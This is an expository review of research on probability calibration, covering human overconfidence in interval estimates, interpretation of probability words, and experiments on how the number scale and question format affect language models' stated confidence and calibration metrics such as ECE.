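A person can state uncertainty about a quantity, such as a country's population, as a range. A researcher can ask for the smallest range that the person is 90% sure contains the true value, or can supply a range and ask how likely it is to contain that value. The two answers should agree. If someone's 50% interval for the population of Burma is 25 to 60 million, they should also say 50% when asked how likely the population is to be in that range.

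The intervals people produce are much too narrow. In *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd*, participants' 90% intervals contained the true value only about 30% to 35% of the time. Their overconfidence was more than 55 percentage points, compared with the 9 points Juslin and colleagues found on ordinary two-option questions. But in the two experiments of *Subjective Probability Intervals* (2004), the overconfidence almost disappeared when people instead judged how likely the same intervals were to contain the true value.

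Hansson, Juslin and Winman (2003), in *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration*, explain this with the naïve sampling model. A person who doesn't know Burma's population remembers that Burma is in Asia and thinks of a few Asian countries whose populations they do know. The person then treats those few as representative of all Asian countries. This last step is naïve because a handful of countries will usually miss the extremes.

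Suppose the person thinks of four countries, with 5, 25, 60 and 130 million people. Asked for an interval that is 100% certain, they say 5 to 130 million, since it covers every case they can think of. But Burma is a fifth country. If it is a typical member of the group, it is equally likely to be the smallest of the five, the second smallest, and so on up to the largest. It falls outside the interval if it is the smallest or the largest, which leaves a 3 in 5 chance that it falls inside. With $n$ remembered countries, the chance is

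$$P(\text{true value inside}) = \frac{n-1}{n+1}$$

For three countries this gives 50%, and Hansson and colleagues found the same in a computer simulation that used the populations of 188 countries. To reach 90%, a person would have to remember 19 countries.

Narrower intervals also have hit rates that are too low. Hansson and colleagues calculate that if a 50% interval is based on four remembered values, the sample's lack of spread alone cuts the hit rate to 39%. The middle of the sample is also usually off-center, which lowers the hit rate to 34%.

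Suppose a different person sees the range of 5 to 130 million and has to say how likely it is to contain Burma's population. This person thinks of four other Asian countries and counts how many have populations in that range. Each has roughly the same 3 in 5 chance as Burma, so the average answer will be about 60%, which is right. Individual answers are crude, since four countries allow only 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. The model therefore predicts little overconfidence on average, but people who answer 100% will be too sure.

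The explanation depends on the judge remembering different countries. A judge who remembered the same four would find them all inside the range and say 100%, so the format would make no difference. Hansson and colleagues accept this and use it to explain a result that didn't fully fit the explanation.

In their experiment, 20 students each produced 120 intervals for the populations of randomly chosen countries, at confidence levels of 50%, 75% and 100%. Another 20 students judged those same intervals. As predicted, the producers were significantly more overconfident than the judges, but the judges were still overconfident by about 10 percentage points, although the model had predicted almost none. Both groups may have tended to think of the same well-known countries, which would explain the judges' overconfidence. The judges then produced their own intervals for the same countries and were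 significantly more overconfident than when judging. Forty students is a small sample, but this second comparison rules out the possibility that the judges did better simply because they knew more geography.

Ilan Yaniv and Dean Foster offered a rival explanation in 1995, arguing that people give narrow ranges because they want to be informative. "Between one million and one billion" is almost certainly right for Burma's population, but it is useless. People who only judge a range have no such motive, so this theory, like naïve sampling, predicts that they will be less overconfident. Unlike Yaniv and Foster's theory, naïve sampling implies that hit rates rise with the number of relevant cases a person can remember. Hansson and colleagues point out that experts are often better calibrated, which fits that prediction, although experts also differ from students in many other ways. Later work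 has mostly kept the sampling idea. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, a broader model of human judgment, also attributes narrow intervals to small mental samples, and *The samplr package*, a software tool for such models, follows the same approach.

Uriel Haran, Don Moore and Carey Morewedge (2010) turned the difference between producing and judging into a remedy. They divided the whole range of possible values into bins and asked people for the probability of every bin. For tomorrow's highest temperature, someone might answer:

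| Temperature | Probability |
|---|---|
| Below 10°C | 5% |
| 10 to 15°C | 20% |
| 15 to 20°C | 45% |
| 20 to 25°C | 25% |
| Above 25°C | 5% |

The researcher can then work out the 90% interval, here 10 to 25°C, without asking for one. This method substantially reduced overconfidence in three experiments. People who had used it also did better when they later produced 90% intervals in the usual way, which suggests that it had made them think about values they would otherwise have ignored.

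Goldstein and Rothschild reached a similar conclusion in *Lay understanding of probability distributions*. They controlled exactly what information each person saw, so they knew the right answer. People's intuitions could be highly accurate, but this depended strongly on how they were asked. People did better when they drew a whole distribution in a graphical interface, from which the researchers calculated the statistics, than when they were asked for those statistics directly. People seem to have a decent sense of their own uncertainty but to be bad at turning it into the two ends of an interval.

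### What "likely" means, and to whom

Listeners have to convert a probability given in words into a number themselves. In *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions* (1990), Frederick Mosteller and Cleo Youtz collected 20 studies in which people had put numbers on 52 expressions. The average for most expressions varied only modestly between groups as different as students, doctors and science writers. Mosteller and Youtz also found that adding "very" roughly halves the distance between an expression's average and the nearer end of the scale. If "likely" averages 70%, 30 points short of certainty, "very likely" should average about 85%.

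The exception was "possible", which people read in two ways. Some take it literally, as meaning only "not impossible", and give it a low number. Others take it to mean a fair chance, so an average of the two matches what hardly anyone means by the word.

Individuals can also disagree a lot even when averages are stable. *Probablement, Wahrscheinlich, Likely?* (2022) recounts a survey by Sherman Kent, an American intelligence analyst, in which 23 intelligence officers gave varying numbers for expressions common in intelligence reports. It also cites a study of international accounting standards, in which German accountants read the probability expressions as significantly lower than American accountants did. Accountants in one country may therefore record a loss as "probable" when accountants in the other would leave it out.

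Suppose a speaker says "likely" and means 80%, while half the listeners understand 65% and the other half 95%. Their average is 80%, but each listener is off by 15 points. If the speaker is well calibrated, using the listeners' numbers instead of the speaker's adds 0.15², or 0.0225, to the expected Brier score. Most tables of probability words report averages over listeners, which wouldn't reveal this error.

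A shared definition doesn't fully solve the problem. Mandel and Irwin (2023) tested how closely 1,202 people's interpretations matched a scheme that assigns number ranges to probability words. The match was closer when people saw numbers, with or without words, than when they saw only words. With numbers, people also distinguished low from high probabilities better and were less likely to use 50% to mean "no idea".

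### Are people better calibrated in words?

One might expect people to be better calibrated in words than in numbers, since they use words every day. Zimmer (2013), in *The Estimation of Subjective Probabilities via Categorical Judgments of Uncertainty*, objects to the assumption behind most research that people store their uncertainty as numbers and can report it without loss. If they store something vaguer, asking for a percentage could distort it.

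Thomas Wallsten, David Budescu and Rami Zwick ran the most direct test in 1993. Each participant chose a short list of probability words and put a number on each, and the researchers scored the words using that person's own numbers. Overall accuracy scores were virtually the same for words and for ordinary numerical answers, and the probabilities of complementary events added up to about 100% in both formats. However, people used the middle of the scale more often with numbers, and they were more overconfident with words.

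So expressing probabilities in words did not improve people's calibration, and it did little harm when the researcher knew what each person meant by the words. But listeners outside the laboratory rarely know that.

Jeffrey Friedman, Richard Zeckhauser and colleagues rounded 888,328 numerical forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament to the few levels that common probability words can express. This consistently made the forecasts less accurate. The Early Warning Project, which estimates the risk of mass atrocities, has cited this work to defend its own numerical forecasts.

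The loss on any one forecast is small. Rounding a well-calibrated 61% or 79% to 70% adds 0.09², or about 0.008, to the expected Brier score. A laboratory experiment could easily miss a difference of that size, so the tournament result doesn't contradict Wallsten and colleagues. The tournament data also can't show what the forecasters would have said if they had been asked to think in words from the start, because they gave numbers that were rounded afterwards.

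### Same probability, opposite advice

Words can also differ in what they draw attention to. "There is some chance that it will work" makes people think of reasons it might, while "it is not certain that it will work" makes them think of reasons it might not. Psychologists call this directionality. Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun showed in the 1990s that it affects decisions even when people take both phrases to mean about the same probability. In one of their experiments, people advised a migraine patient on whether to try a new treatment. Most recommended it when told there was "some possibility" that it would help, but only a minority did when told this was "quite uncertain".

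A table that converts words to numbers can't capture this difference, because "some possibility" and "quite uncertain" would have the same entry. Listeners aren't obviously wrong to respond to it. A doctor who says "some possibility" when "quite uncertain" would have been equally accurate probably favors the treatment, and a patient who notices that has learned something. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that words convey implied recommendations more clearly than probabilities, while numbers convey probabilities more clearly than recommendations.

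Their results on credibility fit this. When forecasters gave an event a low probability, people found them more credible for using numbers if the event happened, and for using words if it didn't. For high-probability forecasts, the format made no difference. Plausibly, people hear "unlikely" as a prediction that the event won't happen, so they give the forecaster more blame if it does and more credit if it doesn't.

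### What recalibration can fix

Asking people to produce intervals mainly shifts their average confidence in a consistent direction. Recalibration works well for this kind of error. If a person's 90% intervals contain the truth a third of the time, anyone who knows this can treat them as 33% intervals. People's guesses of their total scores are also lower than their confidence in single answers, and recalibration can correct for this too, as long as the questions stay equally hard.

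Expressing a probability in words mainly makes listeners' interpretations vary more. The speaker can't correct for that, because one listener may take "likely" to mean 65% and another may take it to mean 95%. Adding a number helps more than choosing a better word, though the number won't cancel the word's suggestion that the event will or won't happen.

Odds make the most difference near 0 and 1, where there is too little data for recalibration. Suppose a forecaster gives odds of 1,000 to 1 on a hundred unrelated claims, and all of them turn out to be true. Even a forecaster who is wrong 3% of the time would have about a 1 in 20 chance of getting all hundred right. Checking odds of a million to one this way would take millions of claims.

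## Experiments on models: changing the number scale

A model can express 80% as 80 on a scale from 0 to 100, as 16 on a scale from 0 to 20, or as 0.8. Models use only a few of the numbers on any scale. The scale also affects their answers, although a model that simply wrote down a probability would do about equally well with all three. It is much less clear that a better scale improves their calibration.

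### A few favorite numbers

The most detailed test is Dai and Wang's *Beyond 0–100* (2026). They gave six main models 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU (which covers 57 subjects), 1,319 math problems from GSM8K, and 817 questions from TruthfulQA (written to elicit common misconceptions). After each answer, the model rated its confidence as a whole number. The prompt defined the bottom of the scale as no confidence at all and the top as absolute certainty.

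On the 0–100 scale, no model used more than 28 of the 101 available numbers, and three values covered 78% to 92% of each model's answers.

| Model | Most common value | Share of answers with that value | Share with the three most common values | Correct at the most common value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42% | 85% | 85% |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 90 | 36% | 78% | 79% |
| LLaMA-4-Scout | 90 | 39% | 82% | 76% |
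| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51% | 89% | 83% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68% | 92% | 79% |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 56% | 90% | 71% |

Gemini therefore claimed certainty on about two thirds of the questions and was wrong on a fifth of those.

Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, found the same pattern when Qwen3-32B classified movie reviews as positive or negative. The model used only eight confidence values and gave exactly 95% for more than half of its answers. This makes it harder to set aside the doubtful answers for a person to check. Setting aside 23.6% of the reviews left 97.9% accuracy on the rest, but reaching 98% required setting aside 39.7%, because so many answers shared the next confidence value up.

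They reduced the clustering by averaging over the digits the model might have printed, weighted by their token probabilities. This increased the number of distinct values from eight to 630, and a user could now reach 98% accuracy by setting aside 28.1% of the reviews. But across four sorting tasks, ECE only fell from 0.235 to 0.234, and the model was just as overconfident as before. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* instead uses extra training to reshape the distribution of stated values.

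### What clustering does to ECE

Researchers usually calculate ECE with ten bins of equal width. If most of the stated probabilities are one of two or three values, the result can depend on which bins those values fall into.

Suppose a model gives 90% to a hundred answers, of which 94 are right, and 100% to another hundred, of which 96 are right. If the top bin includes 90%, all 200 answers go into it. Their average confidence and accuracy are both 95%, so ECE is 0. If 90% belongs to the bin below, each bin is off by 4 points and ECE is 0.04. Only the bin edge has changed, and the Brier score is 0.049 either way. When stated probabilities are spread out, few lie on the edge of a bin, but more than a third of the probabilities each LLaMA-4 model gave were exactly 90.

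A single confidence value can also account for nearly all of a model's ECE. Gemini gave a confidence of 100 for 68% of its answers, and 79% of those answers were correct. That 21-point gap contributes 0.68 × 0.21 = 0.14 to an ECE of 0.15. Relabeling every 100 as 79 would remove almost all of the measured error, but it wouldn't help anyone tell Gemini's right answers from its wrong ones.

For GPT-5.2 on MMLU, Dai and Wang got an ECE of 0.082 with ten bins of equal width, 0.102 with twenty, and 0.051 with ten bins that each held the same number of answers. With equal-count bins, the researcher has to split identical values arbitrarily, because GPT-5.2 gave a confidence of 95 for 41% of its MMLU answers and each bin holds only 10%. Since the model used so few values, it would be simpler to report the accuracy at each common one.

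Clustering can also distort other measures. Merdjanovska and colleagues compared five ways of getting a confidence value. For each, they plotted accuracy against the share of answers set aside. One method is to ask the model the same question four times and count how often its answers match, which gives only a few possible values. This method ranked first when they joined the points on the plot with straight lines and last when they used steps. The steps are correct, because the straight lines include results for cut-offs that no user could choose.

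### From 0–100 to 0–20

Dai and Wang repeated their experiment with scales of 0–5, 0–10, 0–20 and 0–50. They converted every reply to a number between 0 and 1, so 19 on the 0–20 scale became 0.95.

Their main measure is an efficiency ratio from psychology. It compares how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones with how well it could do so if it used all the information behind the answers. A ratio of 1 means that no information is lost, and a ratio of 0 means that confidence has nothing to do with correctness. The top half of the ratio, called meta-d′, comes from

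$$\text{meta-}d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where $H$ is the share of right answers with high confidence, $F$ is the share of wrong answers with high confidence, and $z$ converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. If 90% of right answers and 29% of wrong ones had high confidence, meta-d′ would be 1.28 + 0.55 = 1.83, which is close to GPT-5.2's score on the 0–100 scale.

| Model | Efficiency ratio, 0–100 | Efficiency ratio, 0–20 | ECE, 0–100 | ECE, 0–20 |
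|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| LLaMA-4-Scout | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.17 | 0.15 |

Every model did best on 0–20. The average ratio, including a seventh, smaller model, was 0.70 on 0–5, 0.77 on 0–10, 0.82 on 0–20, 0.77 on 0–50 and 0.76 on 0–100. According to Dai and Wang, research on people favors five to seven categories, but the models did worst on 0–5, which has six. GPT-5.2's gain of 0.03 stayed the same when Dai and Wang made its replies more random, asked it to play a well-calibrated forecaster, or swapped the meanings of the two ends of the scale.

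The efficiency ratio measures discrimination, so it can't show that calibration improved. ECE fell for every model, but most of that improvement may come from how the answers were grouped into bins. On MMLU, about nine tenths of the gain for GPT-5.2 and LLaMA-4-Maverick disappears when bins of equal width are replaced by bins with equal numbers of answers. GPT-5.2's ECE fell from 0.082 to 0.054 with equal-width bins, but only from 0.051 to 0.048 with equal-count bins. LLaMA-4-Maverick's fell from 0.115 to 0.082 with equal-width bins and from 0.078 to 0.075 with equal-count bins.

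The gain in discrimination is small too. GPT-5.2's meta-d′ rose from 1.84 to 1.92, which is like raising AUROC from 0.90 to 0.91 under the normal-curve assumption behind this measure. For Qwen3-30B, the equivalent rise in AUROC is from about 0.81 to 0.83. LLaMA-4-Maverick's ratio rose more, from 0.82 to 0.89, partly because the denominator shrank. That decrease is odd because the model's accuracy hardly changed.

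Dai and Wang's definition of high confidence could also account for some of the difference between scales. They applied fixed cut-offs of 0.9 and 0.95 to the converted scores. With the 0.9 cut-off, 19 and 20 count as high on the 0–20 scale, but only 10 does on the 0–10 scale. A model that is 95% sure can answer 19 on the 0–20 scale, but on the 0–10 scale it has to choose between 9, which doesn't count as high, and 10, which does. AUROC would avoid this problem because it doesn't depend on any single cut-off.

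Some of the published figures are inconsistent. Gemini was right on 79% of the answers it rated 100 and on 78% of all its answers, so it must have been right on about 76% of the rest. The separate figures for the three question sets imply an average AUROC of at most about 0.62, even if Gemini had ranked all those other answers perfectly, but the paper reports 0.79. For all six models, the gap between the most common value and the accuracy at that value also grows by exactly four points from MMLU to GSM8K and by four more on TruthfulQA, a pattern rarely so regular in real data. GPT-5.2 gets only 78% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, which is surprisingly low for such a strong model.

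Other researchers have confirmed the clustering, but the advantage of 0–20 needs to be replicated independently before anyone relies on it. In the closest test so far, Merdjanovska and colleagues compared 0–9 with 0–100. They scored each scale by the average accuracy of the remaining answers as more and more of the least confident ones are removed. Qwen3-32B scored 0.716 on 0–9 and 0.713 on 0–100, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.773 and 0.771. These scores fit Dai and Wang's finding that 0–10 and 0–100 are about equally good, but Merdjanovska and colleagues did not test 0–20.

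### A scale that starts at 60

Dai and Wang also kept the top of the scale at 100 and raised the bottom to 20, 40 or 60. Starting at 20 made no significant difference. Starting at 60 lowered GPT-5.2's efficiency ratio from 0.92 to 0.69 and raised its ECE from 0.08 to 0.16.

One possible reason is that the models still think in percentages. A model that answers 80 and means 80% gets a converted score of

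$$\frac{80 - 60}{100 - 60} = 0.5$$

This would be a mistake, because the prompt defines 60 as no confidence at all, but it would be understandable, and harmless to a user who also reads 80 as 80%. The model could judge its own answer well, and only the converted score would be wrong. It also isn't obvious that "no confidence at all" should count as 0%, since a pure guess on a four-option question is right a quarter of the time.

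However, Dai and Wang's figures suggest that the models did something worse. On the 0–100 scale, the middle 90% of GPT-5.2's replies covered about 12 points. If it had given the same percentages on the new 40-point scale, they would have covered 31% of it. Instead, its replies covered only 7%, or about 3 points. They had bunched near the top, which loses information however one reads the numbers.

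The drop in the efficiency ratio probably exaggerates the loss. The cut-off of 0.9 corresponds to 90 on the ordinary scale but 96 on this one. GPT-5.2's most common answer, 95, would therefore count as high confidence on the ordinary scale and low confidence here, even if nothing about the model had changed.

Unusual ranges didn't eliminate the preference for round numbers. On the 0–73 scale, 77% of GPT-5.2's replies were multiples of five, compared with 94% on 0–100, while a model with no preference would give about 20%. On a scale from 3 to 38, between 9% and 21% of replies fell well outside the permitted range, depending on the model. These scales also test arithmetic, because a model that is 80% sure has to calculate that 3 + 0.8 × 35 is 31, so a failure doesn't show that the model has a poor sense of its own uncertainty.

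### Decimals, percentages and labeled bins

Converting between decimals and percentages takes almost no arithmetic, so they make a cleaner comparison. Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) compared them in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, using four models that pick the better of two responses from other models. They asked for confidence from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100, with two versions of the reasoning instructions. They scored the replies with the Kuiper statistic, which sorts answers by stated probability, keeps a running total of the differences between outcomes and stated probabilities, and measures the gap between that total's highest and lowest values. It doesn't require grouping answers into bins, and a lower score means better calibration.

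The 0–100 scale did better in six of the eight comparisons. For the plain 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it improved the score from 0.188 to 0.143 with one set of instructions and from 0.263 to 0.203 with the other. The gains were small for the plain 70-billion-parameter model, and a version of that model trained specially for grading did slightly better with decimals both times. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026), whose prompts included both a 0.0–1.0 and a 0–10 range, similarly found that larger models' confidence was more stable from one prompt to another. Four closely related models are not enough to show that percentages are generally better, and *I-CALM* (2026) chose the 0-to-1 format after comparing formats for GPT-4o mini.

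Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, found a larger effect when they replaced labeled bins with bare decimals. The bins ran from "Almost no chance (0–0.1)" to "Almost certain (0.9–1.0)". They tested eight models on two sets of trivia questions, TriviaQA and NonambigQA. Some of the models were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. With decimals, ECE was higher in 14 of the 16 comparisons, and the Brier score was worse in all 16.

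The top bin counts as 95%, so a model that picks it can't be recorded as 99% or 100% confident. This automatically limits overconfidence, but it can't explain the whole difference. Replacing a decimal with the middle of its bin moves it by at most 5 percentage points, while on TriviaQA the ECE of the reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen rose from 0.042 with bins to 0.184 with decimals. So the model must also have given different levels of confidence on the two scales. The bins are coarser than decimals and also come with words, so the experiment can't show which difference helped.

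Qwen3 in thinking mode has the same labeled-bin results as another model, QwQ, to three decimal places, which looks like a copying error. Without Qwen3 in thinking mode, decimals still have the higher ECE in 12 of 14 comparisons.

However, decimals often separated right answers from wrong ones better, although the stated probabilities were too high. AUROC was higher with decimals in 11 of the 16 comparisons. For GLM-4 on TriviaQA, it rose from 0.675 to 0.782 with decimals, while ECE got slightly worse. The bins are better for someone who takes the stated probability at face value, but decimals might be better, at least for some models, for someone with enough past answers to fit a recalibration.

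### Five estimates instead of one

In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) asked models for five estimates of the probability that a statement was true, each with a weight for how likely that estimate was to be right, and took the weighted average. Each item started with a short description of a scene and a statement about it. In a separate request, Jhang added a sentence that made the statement more likely or less likely. For instance, wet ground and umbrellas suggest that it has rained, but news of a water-splashing festival nearby makes rain less likely.

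When models gave a single estimate, many of their answers were extreme, which Jhang defined as 5% or lower, or 95% or higher. Asking for five estimates reduced the share of extreme answers by 6.5 to 39 percentage points in all 15 configurations (each a model with particular settings).

| Model | Extreme answers, one estimate | Extreme answers, five estimates | Average shift in the right direction, one estimate | Average shift, five estimates |
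|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 42.0% | 4.9% | 20.0 points | 6.3 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 29.6% | 4.3% | 18.6 points | 10.7 points |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25.2% | 14.4% | 25.3 points | 22.8 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 24.0% | 17.5% | 22.0 points | 22.5 points |

Some of the reduction comes from averaging itself. Suppose a model gives estimates of 100, 95, 90, 85 and 80, with weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.15, 0.1 and 0.05. The average is 94.5, which doesn't count as extreme even though the estimate with the most weight is 100. No estimate can be above 100 to balance the lower ones, so any spread pulls the average away from the end of the scale.

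For the two small models in the table, asking for five estimates also made them respond less to the new information. Qwen3-8B moved in the wrong direction after 34% of the strengthening sentences, up from 14%. Using only the estimate with the highest weight preserved more of the shift than the weighted average in 14 of the 15 configurations. But the weighted average is the right way to combine the estimates if the weights mean what the prompt says:

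$$P(\text{statement}) = w_1 p_1 + w_2 p_2 + \dots + w_5 p_5$$

If a model's single estimate differs from this average, the model has given two conflicting probabilities, and the experiment doesn't show which is closer to the truth.

The experiment also cannot show whether fewer extreme answers meant better calibration, because the statements have no recorded outcomes and no true probabilities. The people who wrote the extra sentences labeled only the direction in which each should move the probability. A drop in a model's answer from 97% to 88% would improve calibration if such statements are true 85% of the time, but worsen it if they are true 98% of the time. Jhang therefore makes no claim about how far the probabilities should have moved.

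Questions with known answers do allow such a test, and researchers have used them to study a related method. The model lists several possible answers with a probability for each, rather than several estimates for one statement, and the researcher keeps the answer with the highest probability. Merdjanovska and colleagues asked for two guesses on their sorting tasks, and average ECE fell from 0.235 to 0.202 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.184 to 0.131 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Yoon and colleagues asked for four guesses on trivia questions, and ECE rose in all eight comparisons. Jhang describes an earlier test of GPT-4 by Katherine Tian and colleagues, in which asking for four guesses instead of one lowered ECE on two question sets but raised it on TriviaQA, which Yoon and colleagues also used.

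The type of question may explain the difference. The sorting tasks had between two and ten possible labels, so a second guess was a plausible alternative to the first, and considering it could reasonably lower the model's confidence. On an open trivia question, a model that knows one plausible answer may have to invent the other three. Asking for more guesses can also change the answer. GLM-4's accuracy on NonambigQA fell from 64% to 55% when it had to list four guesses, and its ECE rose by about the same amount, so it was probably just as confident as before but wrong more often.

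## Experiments on models: frequencies and odds

When the Konstanz students guessed how many of their answers were right, their guesses were lower than their confidence in single answers. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) came closest to repeating that experiment on language models, in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* They gave Llama-3-70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology, at high-school, college and expert level.

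### Ten questions at a time

Xu and colleagues asked for confidence in several ways, three of which matter most here. In the first, the model answered a question and stated its confidence in that answer. In the second, it answered ten questions and then estimated how many it had got right. In the third, it read ten questions and estimated how many it could answer correctly, then answered them in response to a separate request. The table shows average ECE over the nine subjects in percentage points, so 27.0 is an ECE of 0.27.

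| Model | Confidence per question | Count after answering | Count without answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 27.0 | 24.7 | 14.5 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 33.2 | 38.7 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4o | 23.2 | 17.9 | 13.2 |

These averages come from the figures for each subject, because the printed averages for Claude 3 and GPT-4o appear to be swapped. The paper reports that the count without answering cut GPT-4o's ECE by 58% compared with confidence per question, but that is Claude 3's improvement, and GPT-4o's was 43%.

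Asking for a count after the answers improved calibration a little for Llama and GPT-4o and worsened it for Claude. Average ECE across the three models fell only from 27.8 to 27.1, then to 13.8 when the models estimated the count without answering. GPT-4o got about half of its improvement from each step, but the other two got most or all of theirs from not answering first.

Only GPT-4o clearly behaved like the students. On the expert physics questions, the models were so overconfident that adding ECE to accuracy gives a good estimate of their stated figures. By that calculation, GPT-4o's confidence per question was about 87%, but its count was equivalent to only 73%. Llama's confidence was 82% and its count 81%, while Claude's confidence was 85% and its count 89%.

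The count without answering had a lower ECE than confidence per question for every model in seven of the nine subjects, but it did worse on easy questions. In high-school and college biology, where the models got roughly nine in ten questions right, its ECE was higher in five of six comparisons. Llama's ECE on college biology rose from 1.4 to 17.1 because its estimated score was much lower than its actual score. The students also guessed too low on the city questions. This method would have looked less impressive on a test with more easy subjects.

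It's also unclear how much counting contributed to the improvement. Xu and colleagues didn't ask for confidence in each question before the model answered it, which would have separated the effect of counting from the effect of not answering. They also tested a method without counting, which asks for several guesses at one question and a probability for each. Its average ECE was 17.2 for Llama and 16.3 for Claude, within three points of the best result. For GPT-4o it was 21.7.

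Xu and colleagues also found that the models' estimated counts went up when the models were told to play an expert and down when they were told to play a layman, while accuracy stayed about the same. So the estimates can't have depended only on how hard the questions were.

A smaller test of GPT-4o used 100 open questions from SimpleQA, a set of factual questions. When asked for its confidence on each question, the model averaged 87% and got 31% right. After answering ten questions at a time, it estimated that it had got 78% right, but the true figure was 36%. When it estimated without answering, it predicted 25%, against the same 36%. The published ECE of 6 points for this last method is impossible, because ECE can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, which is 11 points here. That gap is still far smaller than the 56 and 42 points for the other two methods.

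### Comparing errors on counts and on single answers

An ECE calculated from counts measures something slightly different from one calculated from single answers. For example, a model might guess that it got 6 out of 10 questions right on each of two quizzes, when it got 4 right on one and 8 on the other. Each guess is off by two, but if a researcher pools all the quizzes with a guess of 6, accuracy is 60% and ECE is zero.

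Xu and colleagues seem to have pooled quizzes in this way. When Claude estimated its number of correct answers without answering the questions, its ECE was only 2.0 on college physics, where it got about half the questions right. Even a forecaster who knew that every answer had a 50% chance of being right would miss the score on a ten-question quiz by an average of 1.2 questions, or 12 points, by chance. An ECE of 2.0 is therefore plausible for pooled quizzes but not for quizzes scored one by one.

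Errors can also cancel within a quiz. If a model gives 100% to five answers and 60% to another five, and four in each group are right, its probabilities are off by 20 points in both groups. But they add up to 8, the number of correct answers, so a model that estimated it had 8 right would get a perfect score.

Both effects make counts look better calibrated than single answers. They probably don't matter much on the hard questions, where nearly all the errors were in the same direction and so couldn't cancel out. For example, GPT-4o's ECE of 56 points on SimpleQA exactly equaled its average overconfidence. The fall in Llama's ECE on expert chemistry, from 51 to 22 points, is much too large for these effects to explain. They could explain differences of two or three points, especially since the published percentages imply that each subject had only 7 to 31 quizzes.

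### Before and after answering

In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, Kale (2026) found that GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and five open models were usually better calibrated on single questions after answering than before. The opposite would be expected if answering first made models overconfident. Each model estimated its chance of success, answered the question, and then estimated the probability that its answer was correct. On math problems, the two closed models' average ECE fell from 0.29 before answering to 0.21 after, and their AUROC rose from 0.61 to 0.77. The open models' ECE fell from 0.33 to 0.28. Most other changes were in the same direction but usually smaller, though on logic questions the closed models separated right from wrong answers better before answering.

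Answering may have two opposite effects. Working through a problem gives a model information about how hard it is, which is probably why the math results improved most. But the model then has to judge its own answer, and models are overconfident in their own answers. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, models gave an answer more confidence when it was presented as their own than when it was presented as the user's. Some wrong answers got close to 0% as the user's and up to 60% as the model's. If the ten-question quizzes involved less working than Kale's math problems, this overconfidence could have outweighed the benefit of working through the questions. That would explain why the two studies had different results, but neither tested it.

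In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) gave people and slightly newer models a practice round with feedback. Both groups then predicted how many questions they would get right in the main round, answered the questions, and estimated how many they had got right. The table covers two quizzes, one about popular culture and the other about an unnamed university. Each question had two options.

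| Quiz | Who answered | Correct | Estimate before | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular culture, 22 questions | People | 11.5 | 11.2 | 9.7 |
| | GPT-4o | 13.8 | 17.1 | 17.2 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9.8 | 14.8 | 16.5 |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.2 | 14.1 | 15.1 |
| | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 13.2 | 14.8 | 13.7 |
| University, 30 questions | People | 15.5 | 18.0 | 16.7 |
| | GPT-4o | 16.3 | 22.7 | 22.9 |
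| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16.7 | 17.8 | 20.2 |
| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.3 | 18.9 | 20.3 |
| | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 14.1 | 18.0 | 17.5 |

In another task, people and two models guessed what 20 quick sketches showed. Gemini 1.5 Flash predicted that it would get 10 right, got about 1 right, and afterward estimated that it had got 14 right.

People lowered their estimates after all three tasks. The models raised theirs in eight of ten cases, and both exceptions were Haiku. Xu and colleagues likewise found that models give higher counts once they have answered. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had underestimated its score on the first quiz, so raising its estimate brought it closer to the real score. Across the ten cases, the average error grew in six, shrank in three and stayed about the same in one.

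Before answering anything in the main round of the university quiz, GPT-4o predicted 6 more correct answers than it went on to get, which is evidence against the idea that answering creates the overconfidence. Cash and colleagues also asked for confidence in each answer, but they used those figures to measure discrimination and the predicted number of correct answers to measure calibration, so their main results don't compare the two kinds of question.

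Nobody seems to have repeated the three-way comparison by Xu and colleagues on reasoning models. There is some reason to expect that asking for a count without answers would help these models less. It helped on hard questions, where the models' confidence in single answers had stayed above 80%, and a model that already lowers its confidence on hard questions has less to gain.

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, asked eleven models to guess the age at which an American of a given sex and current age would die. Each model then stated the probability that its guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Official US life tables give the true probability for every guess. Reasoning models were better calibrated than the others.

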